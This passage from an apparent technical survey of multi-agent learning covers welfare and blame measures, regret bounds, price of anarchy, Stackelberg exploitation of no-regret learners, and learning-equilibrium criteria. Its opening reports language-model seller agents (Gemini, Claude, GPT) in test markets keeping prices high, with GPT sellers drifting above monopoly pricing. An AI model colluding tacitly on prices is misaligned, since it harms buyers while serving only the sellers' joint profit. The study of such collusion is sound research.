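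The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest joint profit of the eleven that Lee tested, but its buyers were no better off than under a monopoly. The market with one seller of each kind scores best when buyers' welfare is included, although it looks like a failure of cooperation on the profit index. The four GPT sellers did badly on every measure because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

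Researchers call it algorithmic collusion when independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the concept emerged around 2015 and became widely debated after a 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reports that the learners in Calvano's paper taught themselves to reward high prices and punish low ones, and that some proposed laws would ban communication between pricing algorithms. Such a ban would not have affected Lee's sellers, who never communicated.

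The choice of algorithm also matters. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* contrasts learners that provably reach the competitive equilibrium with others that drift to higher prices because they learn something like tit-for-tat or make statistical mistakes. Tit-for-tat, which is admirable in the prisoner's dilemma, sustains a cartel in this setting.

Harm to buyers does not by itself prove collusion. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), buyers did worse with learning algorithms than in the one-round equilibrium under every condition tested, but the paper warns that this does not show the algorithms were maximising joint profit. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that learning algorithms can also help buyers. When searching for products is costly for consumers, it finds, algorithms that set both prices and advertising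 bids can settle on lower prices than full competition would produce. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect on outsiders, since the players' joint payoff does not show how large that effect is or whether it is good or bad.

### Turning a joint score into a score for one agent

Welfare describes what a pair achieved, and a poor result may be mainly the partner's doing. To separate the two players' contributions, an evaluator can work out the best welfare that any strategy could have reached with this partner. Call this Wₚ, and let W* be the best welfare in the game and W the welfare actually reached. Then:

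W* − W = (W* − Wₚ) + (Wₚ − W)

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to the partner, which no agent could have avoided. The second is the part due to the agent, which it could have closed but didn't.

Suppose the partner always defects and the evaluator uses the sum of the payoffs. The best welfare in the game is 1.2, but an agent with this partner can reach at most 1.0, by always cooperating. The partner's share of the shortfall is therefore 0.2. If the agent also defects, the pair reaches 0.4, and the agent's share is 0.6.

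The next table gives the long-run shares for an agent that always defects.

| Partner | Welfare reached | Best with this partner | Partner's share | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always defect | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The result for tit-for-tat is reasonable, because the agent could have had full cooperation and gave it up. The other two results are hard to accept as measures of how cooperative the agent is, because it gets three times as much blame for refusing to be exploited as for exploiting a partner that always cooperates.

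The verdict is still defensible from what Baumann calls the planner's perspective, that of someone outside the game who wants only to improve welfare. By cooperating, the agent would give up 0.2 for its partner to gain 0.8. A parent might gladly do this for a child, and a company might want it from two agents it owns. From the individual's perspective, the agent would be giving up some of its own payoff to reward a partner that gives nothing back. Baumann wants cooperative agents to resist exploitation, but an agent trained to reduce its share of this gap would learn to accept it.

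Other welfare functions are kinder to the defecting agent. The next table again pairs it with a partner that always defects.

| Welfare function | Best in the game | Best with this partner | Welfare reached | Partner's share | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product, fallbacks of 0 | 0.36 | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2975 | 0.0225 |
| Product, fallbacks of 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
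| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

With fallbacks of zero, even maximising the product requires some sacrifice from the agent. The product is highest when the agent cooperates in three eighths of the rounds, which leaves the agent with 0.125 and the partner with 0.5. With mutual defection as the fallback, the score does not penalise the agent for making no sacrifice.

An evaluator who prefers to add payoffs can reach the same verdict by considering only strategies that give the agent at least 0.2, the payoff it can guarantee itself. Against an unconditional defector, the best welfare under this condition is 0.4, so the partner is responsible for the whole gap of 0.8. The agent's blame for exploiting an unconditional cooperator stays at 0.2. Kiremitci and colleagues include a similar minimum payoff in their benchmark, but they apply it to every agent.

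A floor does not determine how to divide the blame between two equally guilty players. Without a floor, two unconditional defectors scored in turn each get an agent's share of 0.6. These shares add up to 1.2, more than the entire gap, because each score treats the other player's defection as given.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) deals with a similar overlap when an online platform and its sellers both learn to exploit buyers. It subtracts the harm each side causes when it learns alone from the harm that occurs when both learn. For the two defectors, the baseline is mutual cooperation. Either player defecting alone reduces total welfare by 0.2, but defecting together reduces it by 0.8, so 0.4 of the loss arises only from the combination. Splitting that 0.4 equally and adding the 0.2 from each player's own defection makes each responsible for 0.4.

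The agent's share is in effect a policy regret that counts both players' payoffs, so it is just as hard to compute and can penalise a single early defection against grim trigger just as heavily. An evaluator can avoid the split by measuring only the partner's payoff, as altruistic regret does, but this leaves out the agent's own payoff.

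## When low regret does and does not bring high welfare

An agent can keep its external regret low with any partner, whereas high welfare usually requires both players to cooperate. Low regret on both sides leads to high welfare in some games, but in others, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it makes high welfare impossible.

### Smooth games

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible welfare to the worst welfare that self-interested play can produce. Most early work assumed that the players had reached a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many of the proofs follow a common pattern, and that any bound proved this way also applies to players who merely have low external regret.

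The pattern compares the players' actions with a reference, usually the combination of actions that gives the highest total payoff. Let s be the players' current actions, W(s) their total payoff and W* the best total in the game. Now suppose that each player separately considers switching to its part of the reference while the others stay as they are. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s:

Sum of the payoffs from these separate switches ≥ λW* − μW(s)

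The number λ is the share of the best welfare that the switches must achieve, and μ lowers this requirement when the players are already doing well.

The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Over a match, each player earns at least what its part of the reference would have earned in every round, minus its external regret.
2. Total welfare is therefore at least the sum of the payoffs from the separate switches in all rounds, minus the regret of all players.
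3. Because the game is smooth, the switches would have earned at least λW* per round, minus μ times the actual welfare.
4. Collecting the actual welfare on one side and dividing by (1 + μ)T gives the result:

Average welfare ≥ λW*/(1 + μ) − (total regret of all players)/((1 + μ)T)

This version with the regret term comes from *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015). The term is usually small. If two players with two actions each use multiplicative weights for 1,000 rounds, their expected regrets are at most 18.6 each, which lowers the guarantee by at most 0.037 per round. Syrgkanis and colleagues get a lower bound on regret with a variant of multiplicative weights that counts the latest round twice. If both players use it, their regrets add up to at most about 2.8, however long the match lasts.

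Suppose two cafés each choose between a busy street, where the customers are worth 2, and a quiet street, where they are worth 1. If both choose the same street, they split its customers. The best total is 3, with one café on each street. Roughgarden shows that a broad class of games, which includes this one, is (1, 1)-smooth, so cafés without regret earn at least half of the best total. Here they earn at least 2 in total, because each could earn at least 1 by always choosing the busy street. The guarantee is useful in this game because neither café can reduce the other's earnings by much.

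An evaluator who has the payoff table can use a linear program to find the λ and μ that give the best guarantee, according to *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023).

### Routing with linear delays

The best-known example is a routing game, in which drivers choose routes through a network and the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of drivers on it. Drivers want low delays instead of high payoffs, so the inequality changes direction. Let C(s) be the total delay when drivers choose routes s, and let C* be the minimum total delay. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth when the delays after the separate switches add up to at most λC* + μC(s). If no driver has regret, the total delay is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times C*.

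To find λ and μ, take a road whose delay equals its number of drivers. Suppose that z drivers use it now and y would use it in the best arrangement. Each of those y drivers, switching alone, would find at most z + 1 drivers on the road, including itself. Their delays on it would therefore add up to at most y(z + 1). The total delay on the road is z² now and would be y² in the best arrangement. For all whole numbers y and z:

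y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

Adding this up over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The total delay for selfish drivers with no regret is therefore at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2 times the minimum.

A game with three players and six shared links reaches this bound. The delay on each link equals the number of players using it. Each player has a main link and a side link. It can use either its own two links, or the main links of both other players together with the side link of the next player.

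If all three players use their own links, each has a delay of 2. If all three use the others' links, every main link has two users and every side link has one, so each player has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If one player then switches back to its own links, its main link has three users and its side link has two, so its delay is still 5. No player therefore has any regret, even though the total delay is 15 instead of 6.

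*Learning in Games* (2016) lists the values for several other games:

| Game | Guarantee when regret vanishes |
|---|---|
| Routing with linear delays | Total delay at most 2.5 times the minimum |
| The same, with very many small drivers | Total delay at most 1.33 times the minimum |
| First-price auctions of several items | At least 63% of the best welfare |
| All-pay auctions | At least 50% of the best welfare |

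Welfare in the auctions includes the seller's revenue. The bidders alone could do much worse than these percentages suggest.

### Benchmarks that change over time

External regret uses one fixed action as its benchmark, which becomes a weak standard when the game changes. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) allows the benchmark to switch actions a limited number of times during the match.

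If the stage game stays the same, this more demanding benchmark does not improve the welfare guarantee. Crippa and colleagues prove that in long matches, players who meet it can still end up in any coarse correlated equilibrium, including the worst one. If the game changes occasionally and is always smooth, the guaranteed share of the best welfare rises with the number of switches the benchmark allows.

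In their example, two sellers can each charge 1 or 2. In the first half of the season, charging 2 is dominant, meaning it earns more whatever the other seller does. Customers then become more sensitive to price, and charging 1 becomes dominant. In simulations with Exp3, a relative of multiplicative weights, both sellers learned to charge 2 in the first half but failed to settle on 1 in the second, because 2 had built up too strong a payoff record.

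Sellers who adapted faster would have less regret, but their combined earnings would not be higher. In the second half, each seller earns about 0.77 per potential customer if both charge 2 and 0.47 if both charge 1. The new equilibrium is better for buyers and worse for sellers, so whether it improves welfare depends on whose payoffs are included.

In *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (2025), Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues study games that change in ways players can predict, such as when payoffs alternate between two tables every round. Players forecast the state of the world before they act, and the benchmark is the best action for each state. If the number of wrong forecasts stays bounded, the welfare guarantee is about as good as in a game that never changes.

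### A dominant action that harms the partner

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best welfare guarantee for players with no regret is one third of the maximum. A player that defects earns at least 0.2 whatever its partner does. If we take mutual defection as the reference and consider each player's switch to it separately, the two payoffs after switching therefore total at least 0.4, which is a third of the maximum welfare of 1.2. This makes the game smooth with λ = 1/3 and μ = 0. The guarantee can't be improved, because two players who always defect have no regret and earn exactly 0.4 in total.

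This guarantee rules out no outcome in the table, since every outcome has a total of at least 0.4. Its size also depends on where the payoff scale starts, as does the size of the normalised welfare gap.

Low regret limits how often an agent can cooperate here. If one action beats every other by at least g, whatever the partner does, an agent with an average regret of ε can choose the others in at most a fraction ε/g of rounds. Defecting always earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 cooperates in at most 5% of rounds.

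A dominant action lowers the sum of the payoffs only when it reduces the partner's payoff by more than it raises the agent's. Defecting against a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by 0.4 and lowers the partner's by 0.6, while defecting against a defector raises the agent's by 0.2 and lowers the partner's by 0.8. If the partner lost less than 0.2 in both cases, the same low regret would push the players towards the best total.

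*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) found a similar contrast between games when it compared learning algorithms. Overall, runs with low regret tended to have high payoffs for every algorithm. In the Traveler's Dilemma, however, higher regret went with higher payoffs for all but one algorithm. In this game, two players each name a price, both receive roughly the lower one, and the player who named it gets a bonus. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so prices can keep falling. The study measured each algorithm's own payoff, not the players' combined payoff.

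### How much welfare a little regret buys

Players who tolerate some regret can do better than mutual defection. To measure how much better, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, calculate the best total payoff for each level of exploitability. They define exploitability as the most that any player could gain on average by switching to one fixed action. For a record of play, this is the highest average external regret among the players.

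In their prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the one used here, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 increases the best welfare from 0.4 to 1.0. The gain comes from an equal mix of the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, not from mutual cooperation.

Outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects raise the total payoff with little regret. When the players take turns cooperating, each one cooperates against a defector in half of the rounds, where defecting would have earned 0.2 more, and has no regret in the other half, so the average regret is 0.1. Mutual cooperation gives each player a regret of 0.4 per round, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows it in only a quarter of the rounds, for a total payoff of 0.6.

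The rest of the curve follows from the payoff table:

| Tolerated regret per player | Best total payoff | How the players reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Always defect |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | Take turns exploiting each other in half of the rounds, otherwise defect |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | Take turns in every round |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | Take turns in half of the rounds, otherwise cooperate |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Always cooperate |

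Allowing the first 0.1 of regret raises welfare by 0.6, while allowing the next 0.3 raises it by only 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove that in every game, the curve never falls and each further unit of regret adds at most as much welfare as the one before.

Welfare can rise arbitrarily steeply as the allowed regret increases from zero. Suppose that a cooperator who faces a defector gets 0.19 instead of 0. Mutual defection is still the only result without regret, with a total payoff of 0.4. But if one player always cooperates and the other always defects, the total is 1.19, and the cooperator's regret is only 0.01 per round. An evaluator who insists on exactly zero regret would reject this result, even though the cooperator gets only slightly less than under mutual defection and the defector gets five times as much.

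The steepness also depends on using the sum as the welfare function. If the evaluator instead uses the minimum of the two average payoffs, a tolerance of 0.1 raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 in the original game, because both players get the same average when they take turns. In the modified game, the minimum falls from 0.2 to 0.19 when one player always exploits the other.

The curve shows what is possible, but ordinary learners may fall well short of it. Liu and colleagues also ran several standard low-regret algorithms in the Stag Hunt, where hunting stag together gives the best total, 2.0, with no regret. All of them ended up hunting hare, for a total of 1.0. Those that began with equal probabilities of hunting stag and hare started below the two-thirds threshold above which hunting stag is the better choice.

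### Several equilibria

The Stag Hunt result has a different cause from the prisoner's dilemma result. In the Stag Hunt, low regret is consistent with both the best outcome and a worse one. The same is true in the coordination game, where neither player has any regret at (B,B), even though together they earn 2 when they could earn 4.

The smoothness guarantee for this game is lower still. A player that plays A with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 on average, whatever its partner does. Using this strategy as the reference for both players gives λ = 1/3 and μ = 0, so players without regret earn at least 4/3 in total. The bound is exact, because the equilibrium in which both players use this strategy earns 4/3 in total.

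Whether players reach the top or the bottom of this range depends on their algorithms. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) proves that learners with vanishing regret can end up in any coarse correlated equilibrium.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) proves a more general version. In its construction, both agents follow an agreed schedule of actions that produces the chosen equilibrium. Each agent also counts its partner's departures from the schedule and, after a small number of them, switches permanently to an ordinary low-regret algorithm. The switch keeps the agent's regret low against any partner.

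In the coordination game, the schedule could be "always A", "always B" or "alternate together". Each schedule gives a pair of consistent agents, and the pairs earn totals of 4, 2 and 3 respectively.

The designers could choose the schedule with the highest welfare. Brown and colleagues point out that their construction allows this when welfare is the sum or the minimum of the payoffs and the best equilibrium is unique. But both designers must know the payoffs and choose the same schedule. If an agent with the schedule "always A" meets one with "always B", both soon abandon their schedules, and the result depends on the algorithms they fall back on.

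Low regret can also lead to higher welfare than any Nash equilibrium does. In Crandall's version of Chicken, each player gets 0.84 when both yield, and the best Nash equilibrium gives them a total of about 1.35. Suppose instead that both yield in half of the rounds and take turns yielding in the rest. Each then averages 0.7525, for a total of 1.505. A player who always stood firm against the same moves would have averaged 0.75, and one who always yielded would have averaged less, so neither player has any regret.

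Monnot and Piliouras studied how large such differences can be in games where players minimise costs. With two players and two actions each, the worst result with vanishing regret has at most twice the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium. The best Nash equilibrium can have one and a half times the cost of the best result with vanishing regret, and they conjecture that this ratio cannot be higher. If one player has a third action, both ratios can be arbitrarily large.

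But extreme cases seem to be rare. In many of the random games that Monnot and Piliouras generated, both ratios were 1, and the number of games fell quickly as the ratios rose. In games where learning could do much better than a Nash equilibrium, it usually could not do much worse.

### A partner that commits first

A partner can exploit an agent that keeps its regret low. Suppose the partner in Chicken stands firm in every round. Yielding earns the agent 0.33 per round and standing firm earns it nothing, so an agent with low regret learns to yield. The partner then earns 1 per round, and their total is 1.33 instead of the 1.68 they would earn if both yielded.

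The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to an action, or to a random mix of actions, when the other player responds with whatever is best for itself. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions about the game, a partner can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any agent with vanishing external regret. The partner plays the mix it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the agent has a single best response. Any other response adds to the agent's regret, so the agent can choose one only rarely.

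The effect on welfare depends on what the partner wants. In the coordination game, a partner that always plays A leads the agent to (A,A), which is best for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's commitment does not help, because an agent with low external regret defects whatever the partner does.

Against some agents, the partner can do better than its Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour during the match. Deng and colleagues prove this for agents that nearly always play the action with the best record so far, a group that includes multiplicative weights. It requires an agent with at least three actions, as in the following game:

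| | Partner plays P | Partner plays Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays X | 0.1, 0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Agent plays Y | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent plays Z | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The partner's Stackelberg value is 0.5. The partner can commit either to P, so that the agent plays X, or to playing Q just under half the time, so that the agent plays Y. If the partner plays Q more often than that, the agent prefers Z and the partner gets nothing.

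In a match of 100,000 rounds, the partner can do better with this plan:

1. It plays P for 50,000 rounds. The agent learns to play X, and the partner earns 0.5 per round. By the end, X has a total of 5,000, Y has 0, and Z has −50,000.
2. The partner then switches to Q for the rest of the match. For 5,000 rounds the agent keeps playing X, whose total falls to 0, and the partner earns nothing.
3. For the last 45,000 rounds, Y has the best record. The agent plays Y and the partner earns 1 per round. Playing Z would earn the agent 1 per round as well, but Z needs the whole time to make up for its poor start.

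The partner averages about 0.7 per round and the agent about 0, but the agent has almost no external regret. Playing X throughout the match would have earned it −45,000, and playing Y or Z throughout would have earned it 0. Under Brown and colleagues' upper limit, no partner in this game can earn more than about 0.76 per round against an agent without external regret.

Swap regret reveals the problem, since the agent could have gained 45,000 by playing Z whenever it played Y. Deng and colleagues prove that a partner cannot get more than its Stackelberg value against an agent with vanishing swap regret. When the agent has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so this kind of plan cannot work in Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma.

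But low swap regret for both players is not stable either. Brown and colleagues show that in almost every game where all equilibria involve randomising, at least one player would do substantially better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy while the other keeps its swap regret low.

Such exploitation requires knowledge that a partner may not have. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that if the partner doesn't know the agent's payoffs, then for any method the partner uses, some agent with vanishing regret can keep it from reaching its Stackelberg value. The partner can succeed if it can estimate those payoffs in a small part of the match and then commit to a strategy. Brown and colleagues give a game in which this learning takes exponentially many rounds in the number of actions against agents that use algorithms like multiplicative weights, but far fewer against any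 agent with low swap regret.

A computer can quickly find the best commitment and the Stackelberg value for a payoff table, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best sequence of actions for a whole match against a given learner can be computationally hard.

### Welfare rules and a single deviant

Designers could avoid the problems of low regret by giving every agent a rule that maximises welfare directly. Such rules exist even for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs, but they depend on everyone following them. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines what happens when one player does not follow the rule.

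The starting point is a well-known rule in which each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its usual action and very rarely tries another. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent. A discontent player acts at random, and after each round it becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its latest payoff and ε is a small number. When it becomes content, it adopts its latest action as its usual one.

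In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. With an ε of 0.01, two discontent players who both cooperate have a 1% chance of becoming content together. If only one cooperates, the chance is about 0.4%, and if both defect, it is about 0.06%. The chance depends only on the sum of the payoffs, so as ε gets smaller, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest sum.

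The rule works because an unhappy player disturbs the others until the group finds something better. A player that always takes the same action never does this. If one player always cooperates, the player following the rule only has to satisfy itself. It becomes content with a probability of 10% when it cooperates and 40% when it defects, so in the long run it defects. A rule designed to maximise welfare therefore exploits an unconditional cooperator, and total welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If the partner acts at random instead, the player following the rule remains discontent and never settles on an action.

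A selfish deviant can do more damage. The rule has a setting that determines how hard a player is to satisfy, and a player who doubles its own setting makes its payoff count double in the sum that the group maximises. The weighted sum is then 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6 when the deviant defects and the other player cooperates, but 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 when both cooperate, so the group settles on the first outcome. If the setting is already at its maximum, the deviant can switch to a rule under which it settles only when it gets the highest payoff in the table.

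Shah and Marden study rules that use only a player's own past actions and payoffs, in games where every group of players can affect someone outside it. They prove that no such rule always leads to the best welfare when one player is stubborn or acts at random. They also prove that if a rule leads to the best welfare in all these games when everyone follows it, then in some game a player gains by abandoning it.

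In the proof of the second result, the deviant follows the rule with false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it treats a payoff of 0.2 as 0.01, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9. The other player does not misreport its payoffs.

| Deviant | Other player | True sum | Sum with the false payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.90 |
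| Defects | Defects | 0.4 | 0.21 |

The rule has to maximise welfare in every game, including one where the false payoffs are the true ones. Its input is the same in both games, so it leads the players to the third row. The deviating player gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the other player gets nothing.

These results don't cover agents that can see each other's payoffs or communicate, and Shah and Marden suggest communication as a possible remedy. Having agents report how satisfied they are would not be enough, because the approval signals in the method by Kiremitci and colleagues follow the same formula, and an agent that deviates could probably distort them in the same way.

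The exploited player can't rely on external regret to detect exploitation either. Its average regret is 0.2 per round, because it could have earned that much more by always defecting. Under mutual cooperation its regret would be 0.3, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 0.8 instead of 0.5. A rule that abandoned cooperation whenever regret exceeded some threshold would give up on a cooperative partner sooner than on an exploitative one.

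## Criteria that combine low regret with a good result for the partner

Low external regret protects an agent against any partner but can leave both players with a poor result. Rules that maximise welfare reach better results, but a partner that doesn't follow them can exploit an agent that does. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria that combine several properties. Many require only protection against unfamiliar partners but set a higher standard when an agent plays another of the same type.

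### Different standards for different partners

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for an agent's average payoff:

- Targeted optimality: against any partner from a chosen class, the agent earns about as much as the best response to that partner would.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns about as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. If there are several, the one that is worst for the agent sets the standard.
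- Safety: against anyone else, it earns about as much as it can guarantee itself whatever the partner does.

"About as much" means within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent must reach this level in a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the game.

The designer chooses the target class. If it contains tit-for-tat, the agent has to cooperate with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, which a consistent agent cannot do. But the agent is less protected than a consistent agent against partners outside the class. In the coordination game, for example, safety guarantees only 2/3 a round, while consistency would guarantee about 1 against a partner that plays A half the time.

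Powers and Shoham's algorithm targets partners that draw their actions from the same distribution in every round. It begins by bullying, which means committing to the mix of actions that gives it the most reward if the partner best-responds. If the partner's action frequencies stay stable, the algorithm switches to the best response to them. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has brought as much reward as expected, and plays the best response to the partner's recent actions if not. Whenever its average reward drops below the safety level, it plays the safe strategy for a while.

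In a tournament of eleven strategies over a large collection of games, Powers and Shoham's algorithm earned the most against every opponent except itself. A simple bullying strategy earned more against it, because the algorithm yields to bullying in games like Chicken. When each strategy played a copy of itself, the algorithm came a close second to a learner called Hyper-Q, which sometimes found outcomes with high total payoffs that the algorithm doesn't consider.

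The compatibility standard can be very low. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.2, the payoff from mutual defection, so two copies of an agent can meet it by defecting. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, raised the standard by requiring two copies to reach a result that is Pareto-optimal among all the results of the game, not only among its equilibria. Mutual defection does not meet this requirement.

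The new standard still permits very unequal results. Suppose one player defects against a cooperator in two thirds of the rounds and both cooperate in the rest. The defector averages 0.87 and the cooperator 0.2. This outcome is Pareto-optimal and gives the cooperator exactly its safety level. The algorithm that Powers and colleagues built for this criterion avoids such results by choosing the highest total payoff that gives every copy of the algorithm at least its safety level.

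### No regret and convergence

Bowling's *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* keeps the requirement of low external regret against everyone and adds that the agent's strategy should converge. Many no-regret learners never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if two players keep shifting probability towards the better action, their strategies can cycle indefinitely.

His algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, adds a second copy of the strategy that moves a third as far after each round, then pulls the main strategy towards this slower copy. This makes the main strategy learn faster when it is earning less than the slower copy and more slowly when it is earning more.

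Bowling proves that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 1,000 rounds, his bound is about 188, ten times the bound for multiplicative weights. He proves convergence only for two-action games in which the partner uses the same method without the brake. When two copies of the algorithm played each other in his experiments, their strategies converged in almost all the games he tried. Powers and colleagues mistakenly describe convergence in this case as proven.

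One exception was Shapley's game, where the strategies did not converge but both players earned more than they would have with any fixed action. Bowling therefore suggests a looser criterion, under which a no-regret agent must either converge or have negative regret.

Neither version requires a good result. In the coordination game, two agents that settle on (B,B) pass because they converge, and two that switch together between A and B pass because their regret is negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection passes. Powers and Shoham object that requiring convergence constrains how an agent plays, when its payoff is what matters.

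### Learning rules that are in equilibrium

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) treats the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between designers, since a designer has little reason to keep a rule if another would do better. Two rules form a learning equilibrium if neither designer could raise its agent's long-run average payoff by switching to another rule, whatever the payoff table is. The equilibrium is efficient if the agents quickly reach the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and if any deviation quickly stops being profitable.

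Their construction assumes that both players see each other's actions and payoffs but don't know the table at first:

1. The players go through every combination of actions in a fixed order. With two actions each, this takes four rounds and reveals the whole table.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on.
3. If one player departs from the plan at any point, the other plays to minimise the deviator's payoff. Where it has not yet seen a cell of the table, it assumes that the cell is as bad as possible for the deviator, and corrects this if it turns out to be wrong.

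The threat in the last step can conflict with safety. In Chicken, a partner that always stands firm can exploit a safe agent just as it exploits one with low regret. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe rules can never be in equilibrium in Chicken, because each designer would prefer a rule that always stands firm. Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule deters a partner from always standing firm, but only because it would stand firm in return, which leaves both players with nothing.

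In the prisoner's dilemma, the basic version settles on mutual defection. A second version aims for the highest total payoff and lets the players pay each other. Each player gets the payoff it could have guaranteed itself plus half the joint surplus.

In the version of Bach or Stravinsky used earlier, the total is highest at Bach, which gives the agent 4 and the partner 1. Alone, they could guarantee themselves 4/3 and 2/3, so the surplus is 3. The agent therefore pays the partner about 1.17 per round, which leaves them with about 2.83 and 2.17. (The paper's proof sketch sets the payment at half the surplus, which in some games leaves the recipient with less than it could have guaranteed itself. Half the difference between the two players' gains works in every game.)

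All of this depends on the agent seeing its partner's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz give two games that the first player cannot tell apart. In one, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose their second action, which gives the second player 500. In the other, the only equilibrium is for both to choose their first action, which gives the second player 9, but it would get 10 if both chose their second. Under any rule that works in the first game, a second player in the other game can pretend to be in the first to get 10 instead of 9. In 2026, Shah and Marden used the same kind of pretence for agents that also cannot see their partner's actions.

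*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) aims for a fairer result without payments. Its benchmark maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their safety levels. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players meet this benchmark by going to Stravinsky in seven rounds out of nine, and each gains 1.11. When two copies of the algorithm meet, their total shortfall from the benchmark grows with T^(2/3), so they need eight times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall. One component of the algorithm also ensures that, against any partner, an agent's total shortfall from its safety level grows no faster than √T.

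### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, combine learning equilibrium with a welfare function. They look for a pair of learning rules that are in equilibrium and also maximise a chosen measure of welfare. Their method, learning tit-for-tat, approximates this for agents that use neural networks. In their experiments the welfare function is the sum of the payoffs, and play consists of 20-round episodes:

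1. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum, and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's payoff.
2. After each episode, it compares two explanations of the partner's recent actions. One is that the partner is also learning to maximise the sum. The other is a flexible model that can fit almost any behaviour.
3. If the cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner for one episode. Otherwise it follows its cooperative policy.

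An agent announces when it is punishing, so that its partner does not mistake the punishment for defection and retaliate.

The designer has to decide how much evidence of defection justifies a punishment. Clifton and Riché studied this choice in a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The exploiter tries to predict the agent's test and defects whenever it expects to go unpunished. In the next table, it assumes that the agent uses the lenient test.

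| Agent's test | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Same kind of agent | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Lenient | Same kind of agent | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Sensitive | Exploiter | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| Lenient | Exploiter | −1.41 | −0.98 |

The sensitive test detects the exploiter, but two agents that use it seem to punish each other by mistake more often. These averages cover 4,000 rounds and have standard errors of up to 0.1, so the difference between the first two rows is uncertain. In longer runs, the learners reached mutual cooperation with each other and with the exploiters at every setting. Against a selfish learner that did not anticipate punishment, the agent kept punishing and earned little itself.

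The method assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs and that both designers have chosen the same welfare function. Clifton and Riché call the first assumption perhaps their most restrictive, since an agent that could misreport its payoffs would have a reason to do so. The experiments by Stastny and colleagues, described earlier, show what can happen when the designers choose different welfare functions.

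*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) replaces the single cooperative policy with several sub-algorithms, each suited to one class of partners. The agent searches for the sub-algorithm that fits its partner. If it finds evidence that the partner is exploiting it, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair solution.

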